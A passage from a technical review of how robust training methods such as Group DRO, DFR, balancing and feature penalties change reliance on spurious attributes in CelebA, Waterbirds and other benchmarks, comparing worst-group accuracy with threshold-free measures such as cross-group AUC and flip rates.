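Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, penalise the features directly. They train the whole network with an extra term that pulls the average feature vectors of men and women with the same hair label towards each other. If $\mu_{c,a}$ is the average for class $c$ and attribute value $a$, and $d$ is the number of features, the loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\lVert \mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert^2}{d}$$

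The first term $L$ can be the loss of ERM, Group DRO or another method. For any linear final layer with weights $w$, the average scores of blond men and blond women differ by $w\cdot(\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0})$. If $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ are equal, no such layer can give blond men a lower average score than blond women, although the two groups' scores may still be spread differently around that average.

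Training estimates the averages from small batches of images, which is difficult for rare groups. A random batch of 128 CelebA images contains about one blond man on average, and about 30% of batches contain two or more. When a batch contains fewer than two, the method uses a stored average from earlier batches, which may be out of date. Deng and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

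### New final layers on biased data

To find out whether the penalty changed the backbone, Deng and colleagues froze trained ResNet-18 networks and replaced their final layers. They fitted the new layers on the ordinary CelebA training data, in which blond men are only 0.9% of the images. Gender helps to predict hair colour in these data, so the new layers can use gender again if the features make it available.

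The worked example shows why the result depends on the backbone. If the backbone outputs both $u$ and $a$, a new layer fitted on biased data gives $a$ its full weight, and worst-group accuracy is 57.5%. If the backbone outputs only $u$, worst-group accuracy is 82.2%. A new layer fitted on balanced data would reach 93.3% with either backbone, so a DFR-style test could not distinguish them.

The next table gives percentages on the CelebA test set, averaged over three runs, first without the penalty and then with it. The gender probe is a linear classifier trained to predict gender from the frozen features. DebiAN is a robust method that trains a second network to discover unknown biases. The DFR row uses the backbone from DFR's first stage, which is ordinary training.

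| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, new layer on biased data | Worst-group accuracy, new layer on balanced data | Accuracy of gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.0 → 44.6 | 83.3 → 81.3 | 93.2 → 80.0 |
| DFR | 42.2 → 44.4 | 80.2 → 79.8 | 91.9 → 67.5 |
| JTT | 36.5 → 42.2 | 81.3 → 79.6 | 93.4 → 86.6 |
| DebiAN | 45.4 → 52.6 | 80.0 → 79.6 | 92.8 → 65.2 |
| LfF | 44.8 → 60.0 | 80.2 → 82.6 | 90.6 → 61.4 |
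| Group DRO | 40.7 → 64.1 | 81.3 → 84.4 | 92.5 → 72.2 |

With its original final layer, the Group DRO network reached 86.3% on the worst group. With a new layer fitted on biased data, it scored 40.7%, almost the same as ERM. The penalty raised this figure to 64.1%, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.5 points. Both networks had the same group labels, so the additional 23.4 points cannot come from extra supervision. This gain is the best evidence here that training can change a backbone in a way that still improves worst-group accuracy after the final layer is replaced.

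The test does not show that Group DRO's original layer relied on gender. The fall from 86.3% to 40.7% may also have other causes, such as the different training procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting a final layer works less well on images the backbone has already trained on, which is what Deng and colleagues used here. This affects the networks with and without the penalty alike, so it matters less when comparing them.

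The threshold is a more serious concern because Deng and colleagues do not describe tuning one for the new layers, and on CelebA a class offset alone can raise worst-group accuracy by far more than 23 points. Both new layers were trained on data with the same class frequencies, so there is no obvious reason for one to predict "blond" more readily than the other. But the penalty could have changed how well the layer fits in the available training time, so comparing whole trade-off curves would be more convincing.

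The probe results also don't match the new layers' results on how much the penalty changed each backbone. The probe predicts gender less accurately from the DFR backbone than from the Group DRO backbone (67.5% against 72.2%), yet the new layer on the DFR backbone reaches only 44.4%. The penalty added less than five points to ERM, which is within the variation between runs. Reducing the gender information was evidently not enough to protect a new layer. The large improvements came with LfF and Group DRO, whose weighting of examples may also have strengthened the features for blond men.

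On CelebA, the penalty did not reliably help when the final layer was refit on balanced data, as in DFR, so there is no clear evidence that it improved the core features. Group DRO rose from 81.3% to 84.4% with the penalty, but its standard deviation was 6.2 points, and four of the other five methods did slightly worse.

### The gender information that remains

The Group DRO probe's accuracy of 72.2% after the penalty is well above chance. Women make up about 58% of the CelebA training set, so always answering "woman" would be right about 58% of the time on data with those proportions. The probe was 34.5 points above this level before the penalty and 14.2 points above it afterwards. Hair colour cannot explain the remaining gap, because women are a slight majority even among people who are not blond, so the best guess from the hair label alone is always "woman". A more flexible probe might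 be even more accurate.

The features therefore still encode gender, as Deng and colleagues say. But the view that training can change features requires only that the backbone make the attribute harder to use, not that it remove the attribute completely. The fall from 92.5% is consistent with that, although the mismatch with the new layers makes its practical effect uncertain.

The penalty also removed information about other attributes. In the Group DRO backbone, probe accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick and from 85.5% to 70.2% for heavy make-up, both of which are closely linked to gender in CelebA. It fell by only 3.4 points for black hair and 0.3 points for an open mouth. With DebiAN, however, accuracy for an open mouth fell by 13.2 points, even though it has little to do with gender.

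When Deng and colleagues resumed ordinary training of the whole network for 30 epochs, the penalty gave little protection with five of the six methods, changing final worst-group accuracy by two points or less. With Group DRO, for example, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 44.4% with the penalty and from 86.3% to 42.6% without it. Ordinary training rewards the use of gender, so the backbone may learn to encode it again. The penalty made a larger difference with DFR, which ended at 63.5% with it and 43.7% without it, although the result with the penalty varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 12.7 points).

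### BiasFlow's other results and limits

With the original final layers, the penalty helped Group DRO only slightly on the standard benchmarks, raising worst-group accuracy by 1.7 points on CelebA with a ResNet-18, 0.5 with a ResNet-50, and 1.1 on Waterbirds. The gains were larger on two datasets with two spurious attributes each: 13.3 points on UrbanCars (background and a nearby object) and 12.5 on a version of CelebA with smiling as the label (gender and age). For these two datasets, Deng and colleagues chose checkpoints by average accuracy, which they acknowledge can distort comparisons of worst-group accuracy.

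Most of these benchmarks are small. In a larger experiment on ImageNet, Deng and colleagues added a watermark to half of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy on a watermarked test set from 52.6% to 75.6% and left accuracy on clean images at 76.0%. A class offset probably wouldn't help watermarked images this much without affecting clean ones. However, the network with the penalty was trained with labels showing which images carried the watermark, and the ERM baseline was not. With the same labels, a new final layer or an attribute offset might have closed some of the gap.

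Deng and colleagues also track the distance between the group averages as a diagnostic. This distance is nearly the same quantity as the penalty, so a fall mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty. It also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by 10 makes the squared distance 100 times smaller, but a final layer with weights 10 times larger gives the same predictions. Equal averages do not show that the attribute is gone, and the gender probes confirm that it remains. The experiments leave out close competitors such as SCER, so they cannot show that this penalty is a better way to change features.

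### What reweighting leaves unchanged

Group DRO, JTT and simple class or group reweighting change how much each training example counts but do not directly constrain the features. They can alter the backbone, but the evidence suggests that they change it little in ways that matter for worst-group accuracy. A new layer fitted on biased data did no better on JTT's backbone than on ERM's, and hardly better on Group DRO's.

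The same holds when a new final layer is fitted on balanced data. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied DFR to backbones trained with ERM, Group DRO and two kinds of reweighting, using six image and text datasets. On Waterbirds, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and changed it from 90.6% to 90.0% for Group DRO. No robust method's features beat ERM's by more than one or two points on any dataset. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO's gains come largely from better weighting in the final layer.

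Reweighting features in the final layer probably explains much of the seven-point gap that remains after tuning thresholds. Group DRO can do this while leaving the backbone about as useful as ERM's, but a class offset cannot. Group DRO's higher trade-off curve is therefore not evidence that robust training changes the features themselves. The evidence for that comes mainly from methods that penalise the features directly.

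Better features can still raise worst-group accuracy, but in these experiments architecture and pretraining mattered much more than the robust method. Izmailov and colleagues reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA by fine-tuning ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained image network, with ordinary ERM and then applying DFR.

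## Whether better balance in the data explains the gains

Group DRO, DFR and JTT work differently, but all three give rare groups more influence than the original data does. Their gains might therefore come from the corrected mix of classes and groups rather than from anything specific to each method. If so, balancing the data directly should raise worst-group accuracy about as much.

### Class balance and group balance

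The simplest way to balance classes is subsetting, which discards examples at random until every class is as small as the smallest. On CelebA, it keeps all 24,267 images of blond people and an equal number of the 138,503 others. Upsampling keeps every image but draws those of blond people more often, so that a typical batch is half blond. Upweighting is the class reweighting described earlier, in which each blond example counts 5.7 times as much as a non-blond one because the non-blond class is 5.7 times as large. On average, upsampling and upweighting give the same training loss.

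All three techniques can also balance groups if group labels are available. Group subsetting on CelebA keeps only 1,387 images per group, in total 3.4% of the training set.

Class balancing raises the share of blond men in CelebA from 0.9% to 2.9%, but men still make up 5.7% of blond people. By Bayes' rule, it changes the log-odds of "blond" by the same amount for women and men, so in the ideal case it has the same effect as a class offset. The log-odds are 2.73 higher for women both before and after balancing. Only group balancing removes this gap, so that gender no longer helps to predict hair colour.

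The relative size of the two corrections varies between benchmarks. The table uses the group training counts from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The MultiNLI row compares contradiction with entailment.

| Benchmark | Log prior odds, which class balancing removes | Gap in log-odds between attribute values, which only group balancing removes |
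|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | −1.20 | 5.88 |
| CelebA | −1.74 | 2.73 |
| CivilComments | −2.06 | 0.83 |
| MultiNLI | 0 | 2.15 |

Class balancing should therefore achieve most of what group balancing does on CivilComments, but nothing on MultiNLI. A real network may give the attribute more or less weight than these frequencies justify, so the table is only a rough guide.

### Simple balancing and Group DRO

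In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing with Group DRO on all four benchmarks. They tried up to 50 random settings per method and dataset, ran each five times, and selected the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
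|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Class subsetting | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 | 64.9 |
| Class upsampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Group subsetting | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Group upsampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

On the first three benchmarks, group subsetting averages 82.2% worst-group accuracy and Group DRO averages 81.3%. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group therefore achieves the whole gain on these benchmarks without a robust training objective, and each pass through the data takes about an eighth of the time. On MultiNLI, however, subsetting clearly falls short of Group DRO.

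Class upsampling helps most on CivilComments, which has the most imbalanced classes, followed by CelebA and then Waterbirds, which has the least imbalanced. Only the gain on CivilComments is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Class subsetting produces the same class mix but scores 16 points lower on CivilComments, so the amount of data matters as well as its balance.

ERM's 79.7% on CelebA is high because Idrissi and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, used group labels to choose settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks fell by 15.6 points. The average difference between ERM and Group DRO in the table is 7.0 points, so using group labels to choose among trained models mattered more than using them in training.

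### Class balancing in long training runs

Class balancing can also fail badly. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports on networks trained until they fit the training data almost perfectly, which on CelebA took about three times the usual number of steps. With class upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training, and the networks ended up no better than those trained without class balancing.

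The experimenters attribute the collapse to overfitting. With upsampling, each image of a blond man appears in training about 5.7 times as often as each image of a non-blond person, so over a long training run the network can memorise those 1,387 images instead of learning what they have in common. Well-chosen early stopping seems to prevent this, which would explain why Idrissi and colleagues did not see the collapse in their tuned results.

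So once a network fits its training data, balancing the classes during training is no substitute for an offset applied afterwards. Mor and Carmon found much the same for linear classifiers with an adjusted loss.

Class subsetting avoids the collapse because it repeats no examples, but it can discard examples from a rare group within the larger class. On Waterbirds it leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls. Subsetting helps on CelebA, where the larger class, non-blond people, includes no such rare group. A mixture that discards part of the larger class and upsamples the smaller one did better than any of the three standard techniques on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

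### Retraining the final layer without group labels

Last-layer retraining keeps the features frozen, which makes it easier to separate the effects of class balance and group balance. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of each validation set, using three kinds of balance. All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Data for the final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
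|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class balancing achieves 94% of the improvement that group balancing does on CivilComments, 71% on CelebA and 2% on MultiNLI. This share falls as the attribute gap grows relative to the class imbalance, as we would expect from the log-odds. On Waterbirds the two methods give almost the same result because the backgrounds in the validation set are already balanced within each class.

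Much of the gain remains even with few examples from the worst group. The balanced CelebA set had 92 images per group, and LaBonte and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the blond men with blond women, leaving 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four benchmarks, sets with the worst group reduced in this way still produced 67% of the largest gain over ERM. The classes stayed balanced throughout, and class balance accounts for much of the benefit on CelebA and CivilComments.

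LaBonte and colleagues also found a gain that seemed unrelated to balance. They split the available data at random, trained the network on 95% of it with class upsampling, and refitted the final layer on a class-balanced sample of the other 5%. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than when they trained on all the data with class upsampling. Both parts had the same mix of groups, and the procedure used no extra data or labels. They called this a "free lunch" and left its cause as an open question.

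### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues first looked for the cause in neural collapse, in which training pulls the feature vectors of each class toward their mean. Large groups dominate that mean, so a final layer fitted to collapsed features might fail on new minority examples, whose features are more spread out. Retraining on held-out data might find a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, which could treat the groups more evenly.

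The measurements did not support this idea. The features did not collapse after more than three times the usual training. The retrained layers were still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio (the size of the minority group divided by that of the majority group in the same class) from 0.05 to 1.0. They varied it separately in the data used to train the network and in the held-out data used to refit the final layer, keeping the classes equal and the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM baseline on the held-out data.

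Retraining gave a significant gain only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data. When the held-out data had a lower ratio, retraining reduced worst-group accuracy. A final layer retrained at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained by ERM at that ratio. The correlation between the two was above 0.99 on CivilComments and averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds.

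The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two methods that improve with balance will have correlated results, and each coefficient is computed from only five group ratios. The coefficients ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on MultiNLI. The similar levels of accuracy are more convincing, especially on CivilComments.

Because the classes were equal at every ratio, a correction for class frequency cannot explain the changes in accuracy. The worked example from earlier sections shows what can. With equal classes and a group ratio of $r$, the Bayes-optimal log-odds are

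$$3u + \log(1/r)\,a$$

There is no constant to correct, so everything that changes with $r$ comes from the weight on the attribute.

| Group ratio | Weight on the attribute | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 76.8% | 22.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 83.2% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 89.8% | 6.1% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 93.3% | 0% |

The rise from 69.2% to 93.3% can be attributed to better balance alone, but no threshold would reproduce it, and the reliance on the attribute disappears as accuracy rises. This doesn't establish whether the same happens in real networks. Hill and colleagues measured accuracy, not flip rates, and they leave open how better balance changes the weights on core and spurious features.

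They also use "group balance" broadly to include class balance, since equalizing the classes brings the groups closer to equal size. An improvement from class balancing alone may still come entirely from a class offset.

### The "free lunch" explained

Retraining the final layer gave no clear gain on any of the four benchmarks when the data kept its usual group proportions and neither stage used balancing. Worst-group accuracy was either lower than ERM's or within one standard deviation of it. In this experiment, the held-out data for Waterbirds came from the training set, so the background was as misleading as in the rest of that set.

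LaBonte and colleagues measured their large gains against a weak baseline. Their ERM networks used class upsampling, which tends to make worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, and refitting the final layer reversed the drop. Hill and colleagues saw the same pattern with upweighting, which gave very poor results on CelebA until class-balanced retraining brought the network back to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced ERM. The backbone had evidently kept useful features while worst-group accuracy fell.

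Hill and colleagues attribute the gain on Waterbirds to the better balance of the validation set. That explains the 92.6% in the table above, but LaBonte and colleagues also report a gain when both parts of the split came from the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, a few combinations of balancing methods also beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. With so many combinations, some of these results could be due to chance, although Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples used for retraining may matter too.

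### Balancing through the loss weights

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) balances groups without knowing which example belongs to which. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and refit its final layer on the rest. In the refit, example $i$ has the weight

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

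Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gave the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples of class $y$. $\gamma$ controls how much more the badly predicted examples count. At $\gamma = 0$, only class weighting remains. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example whose correct class got a probability of 10% counts 42 times as much as one of the same class that got 95%.

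On Waterbirds, the ERM network does worst on birds with a mismatched background, so AFR's weights come close to balancing the groups. At $\gamma = 4.4$, landbirds on land have 23% of the total weight, landbirds on water 15%, and each group of waterbirds 31%. In the training data, landbirds on water make up only 3.8% of the examples and waterbirds on land 1.2%. But waterbirds have 62% of the weight in total, so AFR also favours the rarer class, as a class offset would.

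On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ balances the groups. The network does fairly badly on blond women as well as blond men, and because the women far outnumber the men, they receive much of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a second network to find the most balanced weights from the predictions and class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. AFR reached 82.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 86% when the true groups determined the weights. This imbalance probably explains much of AFR's shortfall on CelebA.

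### How imbalance moves a linear classifier

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain mathematically how subsetting can help even though it leaves less training data. They study linear classifiers trained on data that a straight boundary can separate without error. With long training, the classifier approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which lies midway between the closest examples of the two classes.

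Suppose there is one feature, normally distributed in each class. A larger sample contains more extreme values. The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.85 on average, and the largest of 100 is about 2.51. If the classes have these sizes, the boundary lies about 0.67 too close to the smaller class, which is half the difference between the two extremes. Discarding examples until the classes are equal in size removes this shift. If the feature is uniformly distributed instead, the extremes of both classes are almost equally close to their fixed limits, so discarding examples brings no benefit.

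Unlike class imbalance, which changes the classifier's constant, group imbalance changes its weights. When the classes are equal but each contains a large and a small group, the boundary tilts. If the large groups' outermost examples reach far enough beyond those of the small groups, training converges to the boundary it would find with no minority examples, which gives weight to the attribute. Subsetting the groups then lowers the worst-group error.

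Idrissi and colleagues show the same change of weights in a simulation with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. The ERM classifier used the spurious feature to fit the majority examples and the noise features to memorise the minority examples. After group subsetting, the classifier relied on the core feature.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested retraining on real features. Group-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large when they reduced the 2,048 features to the four combinations that varied most. Their explanation requires features with tails, which these had, but it also assumes that training gets close to the widest-margin boundary. Hill and colleagues found that retrained layers approach this boundary extremely slowly, so the explanation may describe last-layer retraining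 only loosely.

It also assumes that features are equally spread out in every group. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports that minority groups vary more than majority groups of the same class along their main direction of variation, even when the classes are balanced. Groups of equal size may therefore still have unequal errors.

When the final layer cannot separate the held-out examples, weighting can work better than discarding data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive how much more each example of the rarer class should count:

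$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The shares of the rarer and more common classes are $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With abundant data, $\delta$ is near zero and the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is the class ratio, $\pi_-/\pi_+$. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, this weight is 4 with abundant data and 7 with five examples per feature ($\delta = 0.2$). If $\delta$ is at least $2\pi_+$, no weight can equalise the error rates. In the 20% example, subsetting the data to balance the classes would raise $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 and increase the error of both classes.

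The derivation assumes normally distributed features and a squared loss. Stromberg and colleagues also tried the formula on CelebA with straight hair as the label. With only 20 examples for retraining, the larger weight gave much better accuracy on the worse class than the class ratio did.

Their result helps explain why class weights work in a final layer but fail in a whole network that fits its training data perfectly. It also connects class weighting to thresholds, because the best weight makes the classifier's constant term zero, which gives both classes the same error. The analysis includes no spurious attribute, so it does not show how group weights would change reliance on one.

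### MultiNLI as the control case

On MultiNLI, class balancing did not change the retrained final layer's worst-group accuracy, while group balancing raised it by six points. AFR reached 73.4% without group labels, compared with 67.9% for ERM, a figure Qiu and colleagues took from earlier work. Better group balance can therefore help even when the classes are already balanced.

Balancing the groups does not explain Group DRO's gain on this benchmark, however. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, group upsampling improved on ERM by 2.0 points, while Group DRO improved on it by 10.4. Upsampling keeps all the data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain its smaller gain. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation cue matters in only a small part of the dataset, and negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs.

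Equal group sizes may also be the wrong target. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, and they cite a study in which the best mix gave the majority groups more than an equal share. Group DRO weights groups by their current loss rather than their size, so it can produce a different mix.

A class offset could still help when the classes are balanced. Lowering the "contradiction" score for all pairs would help entailments that contain a negation, and a threshold search on validation data with group labels might find such an offset. But it would also cause errors on contradictions without a negation, which make up 28% of the training pairs. A large offset should therefore noticeably lower average accuracy, which DFR hardly changed on this benchmark.

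## Whether direct tests of reliance agree with worst-group accuracy

More balanced data can raise worst-group accuracy by moving the decision threshold, reducing the model's weight on the attribute, or both. Distinguishing these effects requires either a measure that does not depend on the threshold or an experiment that changes the attribute.

### Cross-group AUC

Each class has a weak group, in which the attribute points to the other class. In CelebA the weak groups are blond men and non-blond women. Cross-group AUC is the chance that a random example $x$ from the positive class's weak group scores higher than a random example $x'$ from the negative class's weak group:

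$$\text{AUC}_{\text{cross}} = P\big(s(x) > s(x')\big)$$

The score $s$ is the positive logit minus the negative logit. A class offset adds the same constant to both scores, so it cannot change which is higher.

In the worked example, the score is $3u + 2.20\,a - 1.73$. Weak positives have $a=-1$ and weak negatives have $a=+1$, so their scores differ by $3(u-u') - 4.39$. This difference has a mean of 4.61 and a standard deviation of 4.24, so the cross-group AUC is $\Phi(4.61/4.24) = 86.1\%$. Dropping the class prior raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points but does not change cross-group AUC. Dropping the attribute term removes the 4.39 from the score difference and raises cross-group AUC to 98.3%.

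Ordinary AUC, which compares random positives with random negatives, instead falls from 99.5% to 98.3% at the natural frequencies without the attribute term. This is because the attribute helps rank most pairs correctly, and only 1% of pairs consist of two weak-group examples.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed measures of this kind for toxicity classifiers in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). One is the chance that a toxic comment that doesn't mention a given identity scores above a non-toxic comment that does. Where comments that mention the identity are more often toxic, this is the cross-group AUC. Another, the subgroup AUC, is the same chance when both comments mention the identity. If the mention adds the same amount to every such comment's score, the subgroup AUC doesn't change.

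A better core feature also raises cross-group AUC, so it is useful to compare cross-group AUC with AUC among examples with the same attribute value. If the class means of $u$ in the worked example were $\pm 2$ instead of $\pm 1.5$, cross-group AUC would be 98.0%, almost as high as without the attribute. But same-attribute AUC would rise too, from 98.3% to 99.8%, whereas removing the attribute term leaves it at 98.3%.

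An attribute offset can also raise cross-group AUC, since it shifts men's scores relative to women's. A higher cross-group AUC therefore shows that something other than the class threshold changed, but not whether the change was in the backbone, the final layer or a later correction.

### Recolouring and replacing hulls

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, compared worst-group accuracy with flip rates in photographs of ships. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a two-class task in which the superstructure, the part of the ship above the hull, determined the label. They tinted each hull red or blue so that its colour agreed with the label in 90% of the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. They then recoloured the hulls and counted how many correct predictions flipped.

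In another version, they replaced the tint with one of two fixed hulls on each ship and swapped the hulls at test time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, tinted hulls | Flip rate, tinted hulls | Worst-group accuracy, grafted hulls | Flip rate, grafted hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.3 | 38.9 | 19.7 | 56.3 |
| Group subsetting | 42.0 | 33.5 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
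| JTT | 41.0 | 34.3 | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Group DRO | 60.0 | 19.6 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| DFR | 73.0 | 12.0 | 65.3 | 12.3 |

The correlation between flip rate and worst-group accuracy was −0.97 over 35 trained networks when results for tinted hulls, tinted backgrounds and a small watermark were pooled. It was also −0.97 for tinted hulls alone, and −0.94 for grafted hulls over 45 networks.

DFR reduced flips by more than two-thirds without changing the backbone, compared with about two-fifths for a new final layer in the ImageNet background experiments. But part of the reduction may be specific to the two planted hulls. In one of the grafted versions, DFR cut the flip rate from 79% to 8% when the experimenters swapped one planted hull for the other. When they substituted a third hull that had not appeared in training, the rate fell only from 23% to 12%.

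### Why a planted cue favours agreement

Recolouring the hull turns an image from one group into an image from another, so the group accuracies largely determine the flip rate. Let $A_m$ be the accuracy when the colour matches the label and $A_c$ the accuracy when it conflicts. If there are equally many images of each kind, and a matching colour never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the flip rate among correct predictions is

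$$\frac{A_m - A_c}{A_m + A_c}$$

ERM's flip rate of 38.9% would follow from an accuracy of about 85% on matching images and 37% on conflicting ones. When the groups differ only in the planted cue, a strong correlation between flip rate and worst-group accuracy therefore follows almost directly from how the two are calculated. Blond men and blond women in CelebA differ in many ways, including hair length, so low accuracy on blond men has more possible causes.

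Class imbalance can also weaken the agreement. If the four groups in the worked example's test set are equal in size, dropping the class prior raises worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 77.9% but only lowers the flip rate among correct predictions from 13.5% to 11.8%. Removing the attribute term would lower the flip rate to zero. Mohammad and Younis do not state how common each label was in training. If the two labels were equally common, a class offset had little to correct, and their result may not carry over to CelebA. Their five methods also did not include a tuned threshold, which is the case most likely to make the two measures disagree.

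The flip rate revealed changes that heatmaps did not show. Mohammad and Younis made heatmaps with three common methods for showing which parts of an image matter to a prediction. Across the five training methods, the share of importance on the tinted hull varied by at most 0.05, while the flip rate varied by 0.27.

### Ships without a planted cue

Mohammad and Younis also tested networks that classify 26 real ship types. They divided the hull and superstructure into three sections each, replaced every combination of the six sections with parts from other ships, and measured how often replacing each section changed whether the prediction was right. As a control, they repeated the replacements with parts from ships of the same type.

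The control accounted for about two-thirds of the raw effect, so most of the apparent dependence on a part came from visible seams and ordinary variation between ships of the same type. A flip rate measured without such a control can greatly overstate how much a network uses an attribute.

After this correction, the hull accounted for 46% of the network's sensitivity. JTT, LfF and AFR did not detectably reduce the hull's share, although the experiment could have missed reductions below about four percentage points. It is unclear whether they should have reduced it, because the hull is real evidence for some types. When the experimenters combined one type's hull with another's superstructure, the network predicted the superstructure's type in 73% of cases and the hull's type in 4.8%. These results can't be compared with worst-group accuracy because nobody has defined groups for the natural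 task.

### Similar accuracy with different use of the background

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report cases in which worst-group accuracy and use of the attribute part. They paired each Waterbirds image with a version that kept the bird but removed or replaced the background. They did the same for the background and the nearby object in UrbanCars. Their measure, which they call the cue residual, is

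$$\frac{D(p,\,p_0)}{D(p_{\text{orig}},\,p_0)}$$

where $p$ is the corrected prediction, $p_{\text{orig}}$ the original one and $p_0$ the prediction without the cue. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are equal. A residual of 0 means that the correction removed the cue's whole effect, and 1 means that it removed none.

Two of the corrections act on an ordinary ERM network. One edits the cue out of the image. The other, a reset, replaces the network's internal features at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. The best fixed reset uses the same layer for every image. The results are averages over two architectures, and worst-group accuracy is in percent.

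| Method | Waterbirds accuracy | Waterbirds residual | UrbanCars accuracy | UrbanCars residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.8 | 0.89 | 47.7 | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 91.0 | 0.64 | 68.9 | 0.70 |
| DFR | 89.8 | 0.61 | 66.2 | 0.68 |
| Cue edited out of the image | 85.7 | 0.36 | 63.8 | 0.41 |
| Best fixed reset | 91.4 | 0.27 | 73.9 | 0.30 |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO and the best fixed reset have almost the same worst-group accuracy, but Group DRO's residual is more than twice as large. Editing out the background gives lower accuracy than Group DRO but a much lower residual. Ranking these methods by accuracy therefore gives the wrong order for how much they use the background. Part of the reason is that accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, while the residual also includes changes in confidence.

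The comparison favours the reset because the reset is trained to match the prediction made without the cue, which is almost the same quantity as the residual. The reset also receives a map of where the background is, which Group DRO does not. The figures for the training methods cannot follow the definition exactly, because under that definition an uncorrected ERM network would score 1, not 0.89. The gap between Group DRO and the reset is too large to dismiss, but these problems make its exact size unreliable.

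The same experiments bear on whether a new final layer acts too late. Wang and Lu ran a network on both versions of an image and, at one layer $l$ at a time, copied the internal features at the cue's location from the edited version into the original. If $z$ is the original logit of the predicted class, $z_0$ the logit without the cue and $z_l$ the logit after copying at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the copy removes is

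$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_0}$$

This share was high in early layers and then fell sharply, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations, and correcting the original location had little effect.

Retraining the last layer can reduce use of the background. DFR's residual was no higher than Group DRO's, even though Group DRO could change every layer. The last layer draws on features from all locations, so it can give less weight to information that has already spread across them.

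### Erasing patterns from a text classifier

If a network's use of an attribute caused most of its failures, erasing the attribute from the features should help a lot. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tried this in *UNMASK* on the 16-group WILDS version of CivilComments. A language model proposed text patterns that might serve as cues, each written as a short test that a program can run. The researchers kept ten that were statistically associated with the label, including religious words, names of ethnic groups, insults and frequent use of "you".

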